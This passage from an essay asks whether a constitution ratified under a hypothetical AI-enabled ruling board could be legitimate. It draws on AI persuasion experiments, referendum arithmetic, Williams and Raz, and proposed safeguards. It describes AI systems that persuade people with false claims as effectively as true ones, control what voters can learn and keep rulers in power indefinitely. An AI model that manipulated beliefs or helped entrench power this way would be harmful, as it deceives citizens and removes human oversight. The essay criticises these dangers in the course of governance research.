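Voters may also have no workable alternative. If AI systems run the farms, hospitals and power stations, and few people remember how to do so without them, voters might keep the constitution because they are afraid of going hungry, even if the board never threatens anybody. Guinea's voters could say No in 1958 and get help from other countries, but if the board governed the world, there would be no other country to ask.

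The last problem is that the system may have shaped what voters believe and want. They could then sincerely vote Yes in a secret ballot, even if they could dismiss the board and had another constitution ready. This is the hardest problem to detect because nobody feels afraid or deceived.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Some of the best evidence on whether AI could do this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 paid participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

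The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters had chosen the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. After coaching against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. Among participants who had opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

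The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. It sent replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel a partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false.

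In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers followed up in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

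This evidence comes from conditions very different from a referendum. Nobody voted, and participants had signed up to chat with a stranger for pay. A 13-point shift in average agreement is not the same as a shift of 13% of the vote. The topics were ordinary policies, and people may hold firmer views about whether their rulers have any right to rule. In a free campaign, the other side would also be able to use AI to persuade voters.

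But the board could do things the researchers did not test. It could time its conversations for the week before the vote, or continue them for ten years. Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. The board could also stop the country's AI systems from arguing for a No. The experiments make it plausible that a ruler's AI would be a better advocate in text than any human opponent, but they don't show that it could turn a hostile country into one that votes 92% Yes.

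### How much a 92% Yes reveals

Voters may also say Yes without having changed their minds. Let *s* be the share of voters who really support the constitution. Suppose 95% of supporters vote Yes, and so do 90% of opponents, because they are afraid or see no point in voting No. The Yes share is then 0.95*s* + 0.90(1 − *s*), or 0.90 + 0.05*s*. If the Yes share is 92%, *s* is 0.4, so the constitution has won by a landslide even though 60% of voters oppose it. If instead only 10% of opponents vote Yes, the same result means about 96% of voters support it.

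| Opponents who vote Yes | Real support behind a 92% Yes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 89% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 91% | 25% |
| 92% | 0% |

A rough guess about how opponents vote is enough for a good estimate of support when most of them vote No. When about nine in ten vote Yes, the estimate depends almost entirely on that guess, and changing it from 89% to 91% cuts the implied support in half. The Yes share also barely changes with support. With 90% of opponents voting Yes, it would rise only from 90% if nobody supported the constitution to 95% if everybody did.

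To interpret the vote, an observer would need other evidence of how opponents behave, such as a later election that the rulers could lose. In November 1983, a year after 91% of Turkish voters had approved the generals' constitution, the party the generals favoured came third in a parliamentary election. Voters faced a different question each time, but the second result suggests that the first overstated the generals' support.

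A secret ballot makes it safer for opponents to vote No, though less so under a system that had read people's messages for ten years and could probably guess how they voted. Secrecy also does nothing about supporters whom the system has persuaded. They are part of *s*, and we cannot determine from the arithmetic whether their support should count.

### Williams on acceptance that power produces

Bernard Williams (2005) argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that a state has to justify its power to each person it claims authority over, and that successful domination can't be that justification. Under what he calls the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if that acceptance is itself "produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". His examples include people at the bottom of a racial hierarchy who have come to accept it.

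Williams admits that "produced by" is hard to define. A very strict reading would disqualify every state that runs schools. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes how Williams tried to solve this by asking whether people would still have accepted their rulers if those rulers had no force to use against them. It also mentions a test from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*, which is roughly whether people would keep a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

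Suppose the board's AI tells two citizens that child deaths have halved since the takeover, and both approve of the constitution as a result. One first checks the figure with a statistical office that the board doesn't control and finds it correct. If she learned exactly how the AI had persuaded her, she would have no reason to change her mind. The other can check the figure only by asking the same AI. He would believe it even if it were false, so his approval is very weak evidence of how well the board has governed.

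On this reading, rulers may try to persuade people, but not while controlling every means of correcting what they say. This matters because in the experiments the false claims persuaded people about as well as the true ones, so the board's success in persuading voters would not show that it had told them the truth.

If 92% of people sincerely believe that the board deserves obedience, its constitution has sociological legitimacy, however they came to believe it. If their acceptance fails Williams's test, that means only that their belief does not help to give the board a right to rule.

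### Good government without consent

The strongest defence of such an order may not rely on the vote. Suppose the board has halved child deaths, ended poverty and kept the peace. Williams himself thought that legitimate non-liberal states have existed, although he doubted that one could be legitimate in modern conditions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses two theories that seem to help the board. According to Joseph Raz's account of authority, a government is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by using their own judgement. They don't have to understand its reasoning, just as patients can sensibly take a doctor's advice without understanding the reasons for it. According to fiduciary theory, a government is like a trustee, whose authority comes from a duty to act for others rather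 than from being chosen by them.

Rost points out that each theory has a condition the board might not meet. Raz's theory requires that people can judge the government's record for themselves. They could partly do this even under a far more intelligent ruler, since parents know whether their children are alive. But they would find it much harder to know whether another government would have done better, and a world government would leave no neighbouring country for comparison. Fiduciary theory requires that people can revoke the trust, which they can't do here. Rost also cites Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it.

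The board might reply that voters would misuse the power to dismiss it. This worry has some basis. In a survey across 24 countries cited by Forethought, nearly two-thirds of respondents approved of military rule or government by a strong leader. But every democracy takes this risk, and it is usually a reason to protect basic rights from majorities, not to make the government permanent. Good results are a strong reason to keep the hospitals running and not to start a civil war, but a much weaker reason to let the same people control the hospitals forever.

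Even an excellent government might not win acceptance. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also ask who gave it the right to decide. He compares this to social media, which gave far more people an audience, yet people still asked why a few companies should make the rules for speech.

Another defence is that people can, on reflection, endorse something they never chose. Nobody chooses a first language or the constitution they grow up under, and many Americans know how Rhode Island came to ratify theirs and still think it deserves respect. Endorsement under the board's constitution could be genuine too, but it would be hard to tell. A citizen who wants to understand how she came to approve of the board needs to know what its AI told her, what it left out and why, and the AI may be her only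 source.

To find out, independent researchers could borrow the method of the persuasion experiments, choosing some citizens at random and giving them news and advice from other sources for a few years before the vote. If 90% of them approved of the constitution, against 92% of everyone else, the board's persuasion would explain little of the constitution's support, but if only 50% did, it would explain a lot. The comparison would be worthless if the board ran it, and imperfect even if it didn't, because these citizens would still talk to their neighbours.

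### Safeguards and who would enforce them

Forethought recommends that a project that might end up governing the world start with an explicitly interim arrangement and a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. It argues that people will design better institutions once they have had time to think and advanced AI to help them. It cites as a precedent Intelsat, an international organization for communications satellites. Its members signed an interim agreement in 1964 and aimed to have a permanent one by 1970, but took until 1973. The United States started with a majority of the votes and gave it up in the permanent agreement. But the United States needed its partners, since a satellite link to France requires a ground station in France, while the board of an AGI project might not need anyone else's cooperation.

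If such talks fail, an interim arrangement can continue, as Intelsat's did for three extra years. A stricter rule would end the board's authority unless people renewed it. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) suggests this rule for small community AI systems. Her example is a system that answers questions about a county's historical records under a three-year charter. Unless the local historical society votes to renew the charter, the system shuts down, but the records remain.

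The same rule is harder to apply to a country, because voters will renew almost anything if a lapse would close the hospitals. So only the rulers' authority should lapse, while caretakers the rulers did not appoint keep essential services running.

A ballot could also offer a second, ready-to-use constitution. People outside the board would have to write it, since the board would be tempted to offer something dreadful. They would also need trained staff and preferably a province already living under it, so that voters could see it working. Stanger thinks the ability to leave a system makes someone its citizen rather than its subject. Nobody can leave a world government, so voters would need to be able to replace it through the ballot.

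Voters would also need information that the board doesn't control, and somebody would have to pay for it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that people who lose economic power will fund fewer independent media, think tanks and universities. A fund that the board cannot touch would help, but only if its managers are also independent. Stanger cites Facebook's Oversight Board as a warning. The company created it in 2020 to review its content decisions and eventually funded it with more than $200 million, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the Oversight Board.

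These safeguards matter only if somebody can enforce a No. Rost argues that identifiable human institutions must hold the power to override an AI authority and be capable of using it. A parliament with a legal right to switch off a system would have little real power if it couldn't tell whether the system was off. In its report on coups, Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to seize power. Both measures would help keep someone like Matthei in the chain of command.

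Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while taking over, but hopes that some will survive because other companies and branches of government would resist. That is reasonable while those companies and branches are still strong, but after a successful takeover the protections would last only as long as the board wanted them to. The board could promise to respect a No vote, but it gives up nothing by promising this while it expects to win. The promise would be much more convincing if, before the vote, the board gave control of the army to people who could remove the board from power.

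### Whether later chances would remain

In earlier cases, people often repaired a founding long afterwards, when they had the opportunity. De Gaulle resigned in 1969 after voters rejected his referendum. American slavery ended after the slaveholding states lost the Civil War. Opportunities also came as founders aged and died and their successors quarrelled.

Forethought thinks the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that concentrated power based on AI will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established", and quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on the possibility of "infinitely stable dictatorships". No case exists to test these predictions. Such a regime might still end if its rulers fell out with one another, its AI systems failed, or a rival caught up.

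Even imperfect control can remove most of the later chances to reject a regime. Suppose that, without AI, an irregularly founded regime has a 30% chance each decade of facing a challenge it could lose, such as a free election or a split in the army. Over a century, the chance of at least one such challenge is 97%. If AI reduced the chance per decade to 1%, the chance over a century would be less than 10%.

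This changes how much patience a doubtful founding deserves. Someone in 1958 could reasonably accept de Gaulle's constitution and wait to see whether he would ever let his opponents win, but someone who accepts the board's constitution on the same terms may never find out. The board's constitution would also fail Colón-Ríos's test, however popular it was, because citizens could not remake it.

Forethought has a good reason to postpone the permanent arrangements, since people will understand advanced AI better after living with it. But the delay also gives the board time to make itself impossible to remove. The country could wait several years to design its institutions, but it should decide who can dismiss the board, and give them the means to do it, while human soldiers, officials and rival companies can still force the board out.
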